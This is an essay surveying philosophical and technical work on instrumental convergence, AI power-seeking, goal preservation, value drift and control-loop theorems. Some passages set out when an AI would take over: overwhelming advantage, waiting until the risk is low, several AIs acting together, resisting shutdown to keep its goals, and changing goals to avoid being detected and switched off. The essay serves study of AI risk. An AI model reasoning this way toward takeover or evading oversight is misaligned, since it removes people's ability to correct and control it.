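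Few real positions can be compared this way, because most choices rule something out. Tarsney therefore tries a looser ranking, in which one position gives more power than another if its lotteries include a relabelled copy of the other's. Proposition 3 shows that this ranking is only weakly convergent. Suppose one button gives a 1/2 chance of the library, 1/3 of the garden and 1/6 of the quarry. A second button lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same places, in the same order, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second button gives more power on this ranking, because it offers two lotteries and one of them is the first button's with the library and the garden swapped. But an agent that prefers the library will press the first button and one that prefers the garden will press the second, so a random agent is equally likely to press either. A version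 of the looser ranking that also requires interiority is strictly convergent.

Several items on Bostrom's list fit these definitions, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives at least as much power as destruction. An agent given free information can always ignore it and act as it would have without it. Extra money, energy or computing power may improve an agent's prospects whatever it wants, though Tarsney admits this is the loosest fit.

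Gallow and Tarsney differ partly over what they count as an outcome. Gallow counts surviving and doing nothing as a different outcome from being destroyed, and Sia might care about the difference. Tarsney's main results leave out preferences about the agent's own actions. He grants that no goal could be absolutely convergent if agents might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to pursuing it. But he thinks weaker forms of convergence could still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's desires has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

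Tarsney proves that an agent's options can't all be ranked by power, because different agents want different kinds of power. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent veto an outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second position lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that would accept any outcome except one values the veto at 1 and the second position at 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome values the veto at 1/3 and the second position at 1/2. Which position is better depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

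Near-absolute power would suit both kinds of agent. But in a crowded world like today's, even the most powerful people can't hope for it, and seeking power is risky. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence might be of little use in predicting what an AI would do in such a world.

The same framework shows how much risk an agent would accept to gain power. Suppose an agent values a powerful position at 0.9, its present position at 0.8 and a failed attempt at 0. If the attempt fails with probability p, its expected value is 0.9 × (1 − p). This is greater than 0.8 only if p is less than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If the agent valued its present position at only 0.1, it would accept any risk below 8/9. Both agents prefer the powerful position to their present one, but only the second would attempt to gain it at even odds.

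### Useful compared with what?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, the definition needs a baseline for comparison. In one of Sharadin's examples, a job applicant will get the post by doing nothing and lose it by doing anything else, such as asking about progress. Doing nothing is a poor baseline here, because it clearly promotes the applicant's goal but can't make success more likely than it already does.

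Acquiring enormous resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. Sharadin doesn't find this alarming, because an AI would rarely have only those two options, and people could prevent the situation by guaranteeing every AI a basic income. It would be more worrying if enormous resources promoted almost any goal better than moderate ones, but Sharadin thinks they don't. For example, a dollar is as good as a million dollars for buying a stick of gum. On a rival account of promotion, an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes. This account gives Bostrom even less support, since an AI that wants to count the sand on a beach has counted no more of it after acquiring a mine.

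We can learn little about long-running AIs from the gum example, because its goal is over in minutes. A system that keeps itself going for centuries more probably has a goal that takes centuries. But that goal could still be modest, such as keeping one lighthouse lit. Spare generators and a sea wall would make the light a little safer, and the AI could always find another precaution, much like Bostrom's agent recounting its paperclips. At some point, though, trying to add another would put the light at greater risk than going without, because a failed attempt could do damage. The AI would then have a reason to stop even if it cared only about the light.

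Sharadin also considers open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. He argues that even for these goals, vast resources may be better to have than moderate ones but not better to pursue, because they are harder to get and a failed attempt may have worse consequences. Keeper, whose goal is also open-ended, would have a use for another thousand power stations. But if people might shut it down for trying to take them, it could save more books by building ten with permission.

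### When taking power is the best option

Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length on the risk of AI takeover, turns these considerations into a list of conditions in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The essay is about an AI "going rogue", which means seeking power in ways that its makers did not intend. In the standard case, three sets of conditions must hold:

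- Agency: plans guide the AI's behaviour, it carries them out consistently enough for them to work, and it considers plans that involve going rogue.
- Motivation: it cares about some effects of its actions on the world, over a long enough period both to gain power and to use it.
- Incentives: by its own standards, going rogue is better overall than the best alternative.

Keeper and Burner meet the agency and motivation conditions by definition. Carlsmith expects many real systems to come close to meeting them, because companies want AIs that can run experiments or manage a business, which takes planning and some concern for results. But many useful tasks are too short for gathering power to help. He is less sure about incentives, which he thinks earlier discussions, including some of his own, treated too vaguely.

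Carlsmith illustrates incentives with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She gives herself even odds of success, which would bring her about $10 million and a life in hiding. Her choice depends partly on how content she is with her job, which Carlsmith calls satisfaction, and on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, which he calls ambition. It also depends on her reluctance to lie and steal (inhibition) and on how much she wants to avoid getting caught (failure aversion). Each factor changes the earlier sum:

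| Change to the example | Risk of failure below which the agent tries |
|---|---|
| None: power is worth 0.9, the present position 0.8 and failure 0 | 1 in 9 |
| More satisfaction: the present position is worth 0.89 | 1 in 90 |
| More ambition: power is worth 1 | 1 in 5 |
| Some inhibition: the method takes 0.05 off the value of success | 1 in 17 |
| Less failure aversion: failure is worth 0.7 | 1 in 2 |

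If the method reduced the value of success by more than 0.1, the agent wouldn't try it even if it were sure to succeed. This is why Thorstad would leave the bank alone, and why he rejects a common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. That argument holds that people will deploy misaligned AIs and that misaligned AIs will want to disempower humanity. But an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned and hardly dangerous. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that the harm barely counted.

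Keeper is an AI of the second kind because it values only books. Thorstad doubts that real systems would be so single-minded. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had the means and a goal to pursue, because a model gives up nothing by saying the right thing in a conversation.

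### Does superintelligence make the costs small?

Gallow reports that people often respond to the billionaire example by saying that a superintelligence would find wealth, technology and the rest much less costly to acquire, and so would be more willing to pursue them. He is sceptical because a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can't base that assumption on the agent's intelligence.

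He is right about the values of power, the present position and failure in the table, which all depend on what the agent wants and need not change with greater intelligence. The risk of failure, however, depends on the agent's abilities and on who opposes it. Better planning should usually lower that risk, as well as the time and materials an attempt uses. An AI that could bring the risk down to one in a thousand would go ahead in every row of the table. Sia might still hate to spend a moment away from calculating pi, but if it wanted as many digits as possible, an hour spent building a faster computer could soon give it more digits than it lost in that hour.

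Carlsmith gives the strongest version of this case. If an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, it would hardly need to consider failure. If it disliked lying or violence, it could probably find a way that involved little of either. It would then go ahead as long as it saw some net benefit in having taken over, so even a weak form of convergence would be enough to lead to a takeover. Something similar holds if several AIs could easily take over together, or if each could break away from human control by itself.

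Carlsmith thinks the argument becomes much harder to make without such an overwhelming advantage. He finds it disturbingly plausible, but far from obvious, that the first superintelligence would have one if AI capabilities rose very quickly. People could use existing, slightly weaker AIs to improve security and watch the new system. Rival developers would also have powerful AIs, and intelligence makes it easier to get past weaker opponents but helps much less against equals.

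A long life probably reduces the drawbacks further. An AI that will run for centuries doesn't have to accept a one-in-nine risk this year if it can wait until the risk is one in a thousand, and it would still have a long time to use what it gained. Waiting could backfire if its rivals grew stronger faster than it did. But the drawbacks of ordinary means such as spare parts, better software and a secure power supply may never be large, and Keeper and Burner would both have good reason to accept them.

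Greater ability doesn't always remove objections that come from an AI's values. If the AI dislikes a method, greater ability can help it find another. But if it dislikes the result, as a Keeper would if it strongly preferred people to stay in control, a different method wouldn't help. Taking over would not be worth it to such an AI, however intelligent it became.

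## Would a superintelligence keep the goals it was given?

A Keeper that strongly preferred people to stay in control of their own affairs would be safe only as long as it kept that preference. Whether it would keep it depends on goal preservation, which differs from the other four means on Bostrom's list. Pursuing survival, self-improvement, technology and resources makes AIs with different goals act alike. But if every AI preserves its own goal, their goals stay as different as they were at the start. After 500 years, Keeper would still want books and Burner would still want none, and how they were aligned would matter more than almost anything that happened to them later.

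If a superintelligence kept the goals it was given, that would be good for its makers only if they had got those goals right. An AI with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to guard them. Gallow notes that a superintelligence inclined to keep its desires might not let people shut it down to change them.

### The argument for keeping a goal

The standard argument, which comes from Omohundro and Bostrom, has roughly six steps:

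1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future, such as the number of books over the coming centuries.
2. How well the future satisfies that goal depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. What it does later depends on the goals it has then.
4. If it loses its present goal, it will probably stop working towards it, and the future will satisfy that goal less well.
5. The agent judges its options, including any that would alter its goals, by how well they serve its present goal.
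6. Other things being equal, it therefore chooses an option that leaves the goal in place.

In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper that disputes this argument, a commenter gave the example of an agent that wants paperclips and has two possible actions. Each produces ten paperclips today, but the second also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. If the agent counted only today's paperclips, it would have no preference. If it counted all the paperclips it would ever make, it would choose the first action, because after the second it would stop making them.

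To protect its goal, the agent also has to predict which actions would change it. According to *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, an agent fixed on its utility function never chooses to alter that function if it is intelligent enough to make this prediction. A less intelligent system could give up its goal by mistake, which a superintelligence is less likely to do.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Let V₀ be the agent's goal at the start, Vₜ its goal at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. The agent in the argument tries to maximise V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) and so on, so it scores the whole future by the goal it has at the start. A second kind of agent maximises V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) and so on, scoring each moment by the goal it has at that moment. This agent has no reason to keep its goal and, as another commenter in the same discussion pointed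 out, would want to switch at once to one that was very easy to achieve. For example, a Keeper of this kind would make itself want exactly as many books as there already were.

Gallow found that Sia tends to preserve its randomly drawn desires, which gives the argument some independent support. In the example with two prizes, if Sia cared only about which prize it got, keeping its desires would never be worse than changing them and would be better half the time.

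### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025), distinguishes means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom and Omohundro want their conclusion to hold whatever an agent's ends are, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. But means-rationality applies only to goals an agent has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it is not a failure of means-rationality.

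A critic in the online discussion simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She paints all through the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half finished. According to the paper, she was never means-irrational, because she was painting while she had the goal and no longer had it when she stopped.

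The critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. The paper's answer to this kind of objection is that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. But the critic pointed out that an agent is irrational about means when it doesn't take a necessary means, whether or not the failure comes later.

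The critic seems to be right about Marian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports considerable agreement that people violate some requirement if they intend an end and believe they will achieve it only if they now intend a certain means, but at that same time don't intend the means. A new doctoral student who doesn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork doesn't violate this requirement, because she can trust herself to form the intention when the time comes. Marian can't trust herself to form hers later, so she has to act on the first day.

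The timing argument works better if Marian stops wanting a blue wall at the moment she turns away from the button. On a common reading, rationality forbids having an end while refusing the means to it, and someone can avoid this by giving up the end. Rationality alone may therefore permit an agent to drop a goal. But that doesn't explain why a machine would drop a goal if it chose all its actions by their expected effect on that goal. Keeper would predict fewer books if it stopped caring about them, so it would rank that option low even if the option were rationally permissible. Southan says that the argument doesn't predict what agents will do, and that preserving a goal is usually rational.

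Southan's reply to another commenter shows that the two sides disagree about whether an agent can fail at a goal it has abandoned. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. The commenter counted one failure, because she was offered cake and didn't eat it. Southan counted none, because by Tuesday it was no longer her goal. Some goals do apply only while a person still has them. Someone who plans to swim tomorrow may want to swim only if she still feels like it in the morning. But Keeper's goal is about books, so a burnt library is a loss by that goal's standard even if Keeper has stopped caring by the time of the fire.

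The dispute is partly about which sort of goal AIs will have. One commenter thought AIs would plausibly have lasting goals, because humans roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan also found this plausible, but noted that it makes the argument narrower than Omohundro and Bostrom might like, since they wanted it to cover minds radically unlike any we know. It seems fair to expect agents like Keeper and Burner to preserve their goals, even though rationality doesn't require this of every agent.

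Even an agent with a lasting goal may plan only a short way ahead. One example from the discussion is a machine that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone and plans only two steps ahead. Its best plan is to get materials and then make paperclips. If killing wouldn't produce more paperclips in the second step, the machine could drop its goal of not killing during the first step and foresee no loss. This would become a problem later, when killing did become useful. A machine that planned in short stretches could lose parts of its goal this way even if it ran for centuries.

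### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Sometimes the best way to achieve a goal is to give it up. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it makes Sia want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one switches its goal back. If Sia keeps its original goal, it can never press the left-hand button. If it accepts the change, it will alternate between the two and press the left-hand button 50 times in 100 presses.

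A more realistic reason to change a goal is that others can read it. The commenter with the paperclip example added that such an agent might change its goal if people would otherwise discover what it wanted and switch it off. Gallow describes a game, devised for a different purpose, that shows how much an agent could gain by changing its goal. Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday, people who had analysed its program predicted whether it would hand over one paperclip at the end of the game. If they predicted that it would, they gave it 100 paperclips. Their predictions are never wrong. They will tell Sia the prediction unless it first gives them 90 paperclips.

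Once Sia knows the prediction, it has no reason to hand over the paperclip. The people will have foreseen this, so it ends with nothing. If it gives up paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, it can treat its own choice as a sign of what they predicted. It then hands over the one paperclip and ends with 9. If it could bind itself from the start to hand over the paperclip whatever it heard, it would end with 99. It could do this by acquiring a desire to hand the paperclip over, and this small change of goal would leave it with 90 more paperclips than staying ignorant would.

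AIs could also change their goals to make a bargain with each other. Suppose Keeper shares a planet with Gardener, an AI that wants only gardens. A war would destroy 40 per cent of the planet's resources and give each an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 30 per cent. If both rewrote themselves to value books and gardens equally, each original goal would get 50 per cent. Either could break a promise to share once it got ahead, but if they can read each other's code, each can check that the other has changed its goals. Keeper and Burner could not make this bargain, because any gain for one is a loss for the other.

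In all these cases the AI judges the change by its old goal, so its alignment history still shapes what it becomes. But a long series of bargains could leave the first goal with little weight. If the merged AI made another equal bargain with a newcomer, books would count for only a quarter of what the resulting AI valued, although it would have more resources.

### When the agent's concepts change

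An agent might also guard its goal perfectly but eventually no longer know what the goal means. Jessica Taylor points out in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that the simplest way to specify a utility function is to start with an ontology, a theory of what kinds of thing exist, and assign scores to those things. A more intelligent agent will usually arrive at a more realistic ontology, which may not include the things it used to score. People have had some experience of this. Evolution gave them desires for food and social acceptance long before anyone knew physics, and some people who learn physics come to feel that free will and morality are fake.

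Keeper's makers may have had printed volumes in mind. Centuries later, Keeper could store texts in DNA, or build a small device that could print any of a billion novels on request. It would have to decide whether the device contained a billion books, one book or none. If every stored copy of a text counted, the best plan might be to cover the planet in memory chips holding the same very short story. These interpretations of "book" all agree on every book Keeper had encountered when its makers switched it on, so wanting to preserve its goal doesn't help Keeper choose between them.

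One possible solution is to translate each state of the world from the new ontology into the old one and then apply the old scores. Taylor finds the known ways of doing this unsatisfying, including those proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and doubts that a satisfactory one exists. If none exists, an AI's goals could move a long way from what its makers intended even if the AI never stopped guarding them. But this wouldn't necessarily make different AIs' goals converge. Burner would face the same puzzle about the device, and it could settle on the same definition of a book as Keeper while still wanting no books to exist.

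### Would reflection make final goals converge?

Final goals would converge only if reflection pushed different minds in the same direction. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, gives one reason to expect this. A superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and give up any goal that conflicted with them. Keeper and Burner would then eventually agree about books, and from that point it would no longer matter how each had been aligned.

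Someone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can agree that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would find them, but deny that this would change what it wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a person's attitudes fit together from what the person has reason to do. In its example, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. His intention to press the button fits his other attitudes, but if reasons depend on what is really valuable, he ought not to press it. Burner could likewise know that it ought to spare a library and still plan to burn it, without any error in its reasoning.

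A moral realist may answer that intelligence includes the ability to assess one's goals, and that a system without this ability is only a very good planner. But the danger comes from very good planners, whether or not they count as intelligent. Southan, whose paper doesn't assume moral realism, agrees that even if it is true, a pure egoist might want to remain one. Goal preservation makes convergence harder still, because a Keeper that expected moral inquiry to turn it away from books would have a reason to avoid it. But it might not foresee the change, and training could produce systems that revise their goals when they find good reasons to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating unfriendly AI as likely just because it is possible. These replies show that a superintelligence could remain unmoved by moral truth, but they don't show how many would.

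The British philosopher Nick Land expects a much less comforting convergence, in which intelligence comes to value its own growth. Nearly any goal gives a mind some reason to become more intelligent. Land takes this shared means to be what intelligent minds are really after, so he thinks they would outgrow a fixation on books or paperclips. Taylor, who credits Land with inspiring much of *The Obliqueness Thesis*, turns this into a "Diagonality Thesis", which holds that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases.

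Taylor rejects that thesis because ideal rationality allows too many starting points. An ideally rational agent must update its probabilities consistently on new evidence and rank its options consistently, but it could start with any utility function and any of many views about claims that nobody can test. An orthogonalist would add that Land has mistaken a means for an end. Keeper wants more intelligence because a better planner saves more books. If another century of improving itself would save fewer books than a century of printing, it has reason to start printing. It would also have reason to guard against coming to value intelligence for its own sake, as it would against any other change of goal. Land's prediction is more plausible where minds that put everything into growth can outcompete those that stop to print books, but the convergence would then come mainly from selection rather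 than reflection.

### Between independence and convergence

Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. It holds that making an intelligent agent pursue a particular goal is no harder than computing how to achieve that goal. Taylor argues that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. In Taylor's view, much of a mind is oblique, meaning that greater intelligence changes it but doesn't make all minds converge.

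Taylor argues that more intelligent agents should tend to get rid of inconsistent preferences, which changes what they value. For example, an agent that prefers a library to a garden, a garden to a quarry and a quarry to a library will pay a little for each swap until it is back where it began with less money. Thinking also reveals similarities that people had overlooked. Someone who believes that being the same person depends on keeping the same atoms may give up that belief on learning that different atoms could be arranged identically. Taylor finds it hard to describe this as learning a new fact while one's values stay the same.

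Taylor's technical model is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A growing number of programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover determines which bets win. Some statements can't be proved or disproved, and their probabilities can settle at many different values, so reasoners using the method can end up with different views. But before those probabilities settle, they still shift as the system makes them consistent with its other beliefs. If some of the statements were about how good various outcomes are, the system's values would shift too.

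A further argument, which Taylor considers weaker, is that a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in values, so that two AIs make the same choices. Suppose Keeper thinks there is a one in three chance of a flood. A flood wall would save 6 million books if the flood came, and a new roof would save 2 million if it didn't. On average the wall saves 2 million and the roof about 1.3 million, so Keeper builds the wall. Another AI might put the chance of a flood at one in two but count each book saved from a flood as half a book. It would score the wall at 1.5 million and the roof at 1 million, and would also build the wall. Since the ratio between the scores is the same, nobody could tell the two AIs apart from such choices. An orthogonalist can reply that this only limits what outsiders can infer. Keeper's designers may have stored its goal separately from its forecasts, in which case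 the difference is real even if its behaviour doesn't reveal it.

These arguments are most convincing for a mind that is still developing. A muddled system has many inconsistencies to remove, and its values could change a lot before it could protect them. A mature superintelligence would have fewer inconsistencies left. Taylor also says that a logical inductor tends not to revise its views on undecidable statements too often, because others could exploit the changes, so this account still includes something like goal preservation.

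Taylor nevertheless guesses that the relation between intelligence and values is only three degrees from complete convergence, though he admits it is unclear what that number would measure. On this view, nobody can have a large effect on the far future without accepting some of the changes in values that greater intelligence brings. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the essay that alignment is as important as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. That seems right as long as some of the values an AI could end up with are better for people than others, and its initial values affect which ones it reaches. But developers who accepted Taylor's view would have to consider how an AI's goal was likely to drift as well as what the goal was at the start.

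### Many values instead of one

All these positions treat an advanced agent as having, or moving towards, one consistent set of preferences. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that capable agents would keep many values that partly conflict. Living things must keep producing their own parts or die, and natural selection has given them many internal mechanisms that stand in for selection itself. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. These mechanisms evolved at different times and respond to different situations, so they can conflict, as when a hungry person overeats and remembers their diet afterwards. Heylighen thinks such inconsistency is useful because a concern that lost out at first, such as fear, can take over when the animal hears a twig crack.

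An agent with a single overriding goal would lack this flexibility. It would also have to work out how every possible action affected that goal. Heylighen's example is a paperclip factory with the supposed sub-goal of eliminating obstacles, which include hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and nesting birds. The remedies interfere with one another. For instance, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal can rust. The number of combinations grows so fast that no physically possible computer could check them all. Heylighen concludes that the usual argument for instrumental convergence fails, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to reduce its many values to one.

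An orthogonalist can accept nearly all of this about how agents think and still reject the conclusion. Chess programs can't check every possible game, but they play to win and do it extremely well by using rules of thumb to ignore most moves. Keeper could have thousands of such rules, some of them in conflict, and keep or discard each according to how many books that rule saved. Similarly, in Heylighen's own account of evolution, the many mechanisms in an animal all stand in for the single test of fitness. An agent can also gain from eliminating some obstacles without eliminating all of them.

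If an AI did have many final values, they could moderate its behaviour, because a plan that was extreme by one standard would often be bad by another. They would also complicate goal preservation, since the value that most influenced the AI's decisions one day might not do so the next. But those values wouldn't necessarily be good ones. An AI could care about books, symmetry, magnetism and the colour green without caring about people at all.

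Heylighen's main reason for reassurance is that large language models absorb human values from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen also argues that these models have no drive to preserve themselves, since they produce answers for others and do nothing to maintain themselves. This second reason would not apply to a fully autonomous AI such as Keeper, which would have to make its own spare parts and secure its own electricity. Heylighen traces the values of living things to the need to keep such processes going.

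## Which control parts does every self-maintaining AI need?

Any fully autonomous AI would need machinery to make spare parts and secure electricity, and much of that machinery would probably be similar from one AI to another. How much this matters for alignment depends on whether having similar machinery also leads to having similar goals.

### The control loop

In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen breaks control into five steps that repeat for as long as the controller runs. Suppose Keeper has to hold a data centre between 18 and 27 °C:

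1. Detect: thermometers, flow meters and a weather station report conditions in and around the building.
2. Model: from these readings, Keeper estimates things it can't measure directly, such as the heat coming off each row of processors and the wear on a pump.
3. Simulate: it predicts what will happen next. If the pump fails, the hall will reach 31 °C in twenty minutes.
4. Compare: it checks the prediction against the permitted range and finds it 4 degrees too high.
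5. Correct: it starts a spare pump or moves some of the computing elsewhere, and new readings show whether this worked.

Ellen is mainly concerned with keeping an AI's effects safe for people, so the fourth step in Ellen's version compares those effects with reference values for human safety. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe a shorter loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. They add that a controller needs "requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. For example, a data centre that predicted its own overheating perfectly could still overheat if it had no spare pump.

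Some controllers, such as household thermostats, detect, compare and correct without predicting anything, so the room has to get cold before the heating comes on. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes two ways a cow keeps warm. When its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Nerves in its skin can also detect an icy wind, and the cow then starts to warm itself before its blood temperature drops. A regulator that responds only to errors always leaves some variation, whereas one that responds to the causes of errors can in principle remove it all.

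This is a good reason to include a model, but it doesn't prove that a controller must have one. Several theorems are meant to prove that.

### Does every good controller contain a model?

The best-known result is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. It concerns a system whose state varies, a regulator that chooses actions, and an outcome that depends on both. The regulator succeeds to the extent that it lowers the entropy of the outcomes, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes become harder to predict.

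Suppose the computing load is light half the time and heavy the other half. Low cooling under a light load and high cooling under a heavy load both give 22 °C, but low cooling under a heavy load gives 30 °C. A regulator that always matches the cooling to the load keeps the temperature at 22 °C, so the temperature's entropy is zero. If the regulator instead chooses high or low cooling at random, with equal probability, whenever the load is heavy, the temperature is 22 °C three-quarters of the time and 30 °C the rest, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Making the more common outcome even more common always lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead from the same state to different outcomes. If several actions lead from a state to the same outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its action is then a function of the system's state, which is all Conant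 and Ashby mean by a model.

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests more than the paper proves. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that a device that just output this state would count as a model. The theorem also measures success by how low the entropy of the outcome is, so a regulator that overheated the servers to exactly 60 °C every day would get the best possible score, an entropy of zero.

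Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator a memory. It receives some information, stores a summary, and only later learns its task. If it must perform optimally, store as little as possible and be ready for a wide enough range of tasks, its summary must be equivalent to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's possible states. A long-running AI would come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since it can't keep every reading for 500 years or foresee everything it will need the readings for. But it would only need to approximate the ideal summary, because no real system performs optimally.

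Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, but they use a weaker definition of a model. A machine is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings never leave a "good set" of conditions, such as those in which the hall is between 18 and 27 °C. An observer can then interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which change consistently as readings come in. The theorem even applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the observer can only attribute to it a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a model can be more or less trivial, depending on how closely the regulator's state is linked to its surroundings.

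Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it as saying that, under certain conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. Suppose the outdoor temperature rises and falls every 24 hours, and the controller receives only the difference between the hall's temperature and its target. If control is perfect, this difference is always zero, so the controller gets no information about the weather from it. The cooling still has to rise and fall with the outdoor temperature, so the controller must generate a 24-hour cycle internally.

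Alfred Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle*, a guide to a more abstract version, sets out three conditions. The whole system must stay within a set of good states. While it does, the controller's present state alone must determine its next one. Any two good states must also eventually lead to different behaviour by the controller. If all three hold, each good state of the system corresponds to exactly one state of the controller, and the two change in step. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the principle assumes the controller can't affect the source of the disturbances. That is reasonable when the source is the weather around one building, but it fits Keeper poorly, because Keeper is changing the planet around it by covering it with power stations.

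### What general competence requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is more relevant to a superintelligence. It proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however its makers designed or trained it. This model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

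The setting is a Markov decision process without rewards, in which the agent can see the current state and the transition probabilities never change. The agent takes as input a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a spare pump starts with probability P whenever Keeper switches it on. An examiner tells Keeper to make one of two things true over 100 attempts: either the pump starts at most r times, or it starts more than r times. Keeper's first action shows which it has chosen. If P is 0.9, a perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 95, and it switches at about 90. Its choices therefore reveal the probability to someone who has never seen the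 pump or Keeper's code. For imperfect agents, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 4.5 percentage points of the truth. An agent that does only half as well as possible still gives an estimate within 6 points. The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a failure that happens once in a thousand times, with the same n and δ, it allows an error of nearly five times the failure's own probability. A very competent machine could therefore still have a poor idea of the rare accidents it would eventually meet over several centuries.

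Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their method recovered fairly accurate models of that world even though the agents failed completely at some goals, and the models' average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem doesn't hold for agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action. The probabilities can't be recovered even from perfect behaviour of this kind, so the theorem doesn't rule out a thermostat that works without a world model.

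*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment, and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough. But both proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing is ever lost for good. This excludes accidents that a self-maintaining AI would have to guard against, such as a fire that destroys its last chip plant. The proofs also assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, whereas such an AI would change the world as it acted. The theorems therefore don't strictly prove that it would need a world model, though it is hard to imagine it coping without one. They also show only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

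Two AIs could also have quite different world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world, in more or less detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. Keeper might know a lot about the acids that make paper crumble, and Burner about the temperature at which it catches fire. Their models would overlap most on what both need to run, such as pumps.

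### Parts that make parts

Controlling a pump is not enough if nobody can replace it. Ellen points out that hardware wears out, so a fully autonomous AI has to make new parts, and it must do so using parts that are wearing out themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself in a lecture in 1948, five years before the discovery of the structure of DNA. His design has four components:

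- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it;
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions;
- a controller, which has the constructor build a new machine, has the copier duplicate the description, and gives the new machine the duplicate;
- a description of the other three components.

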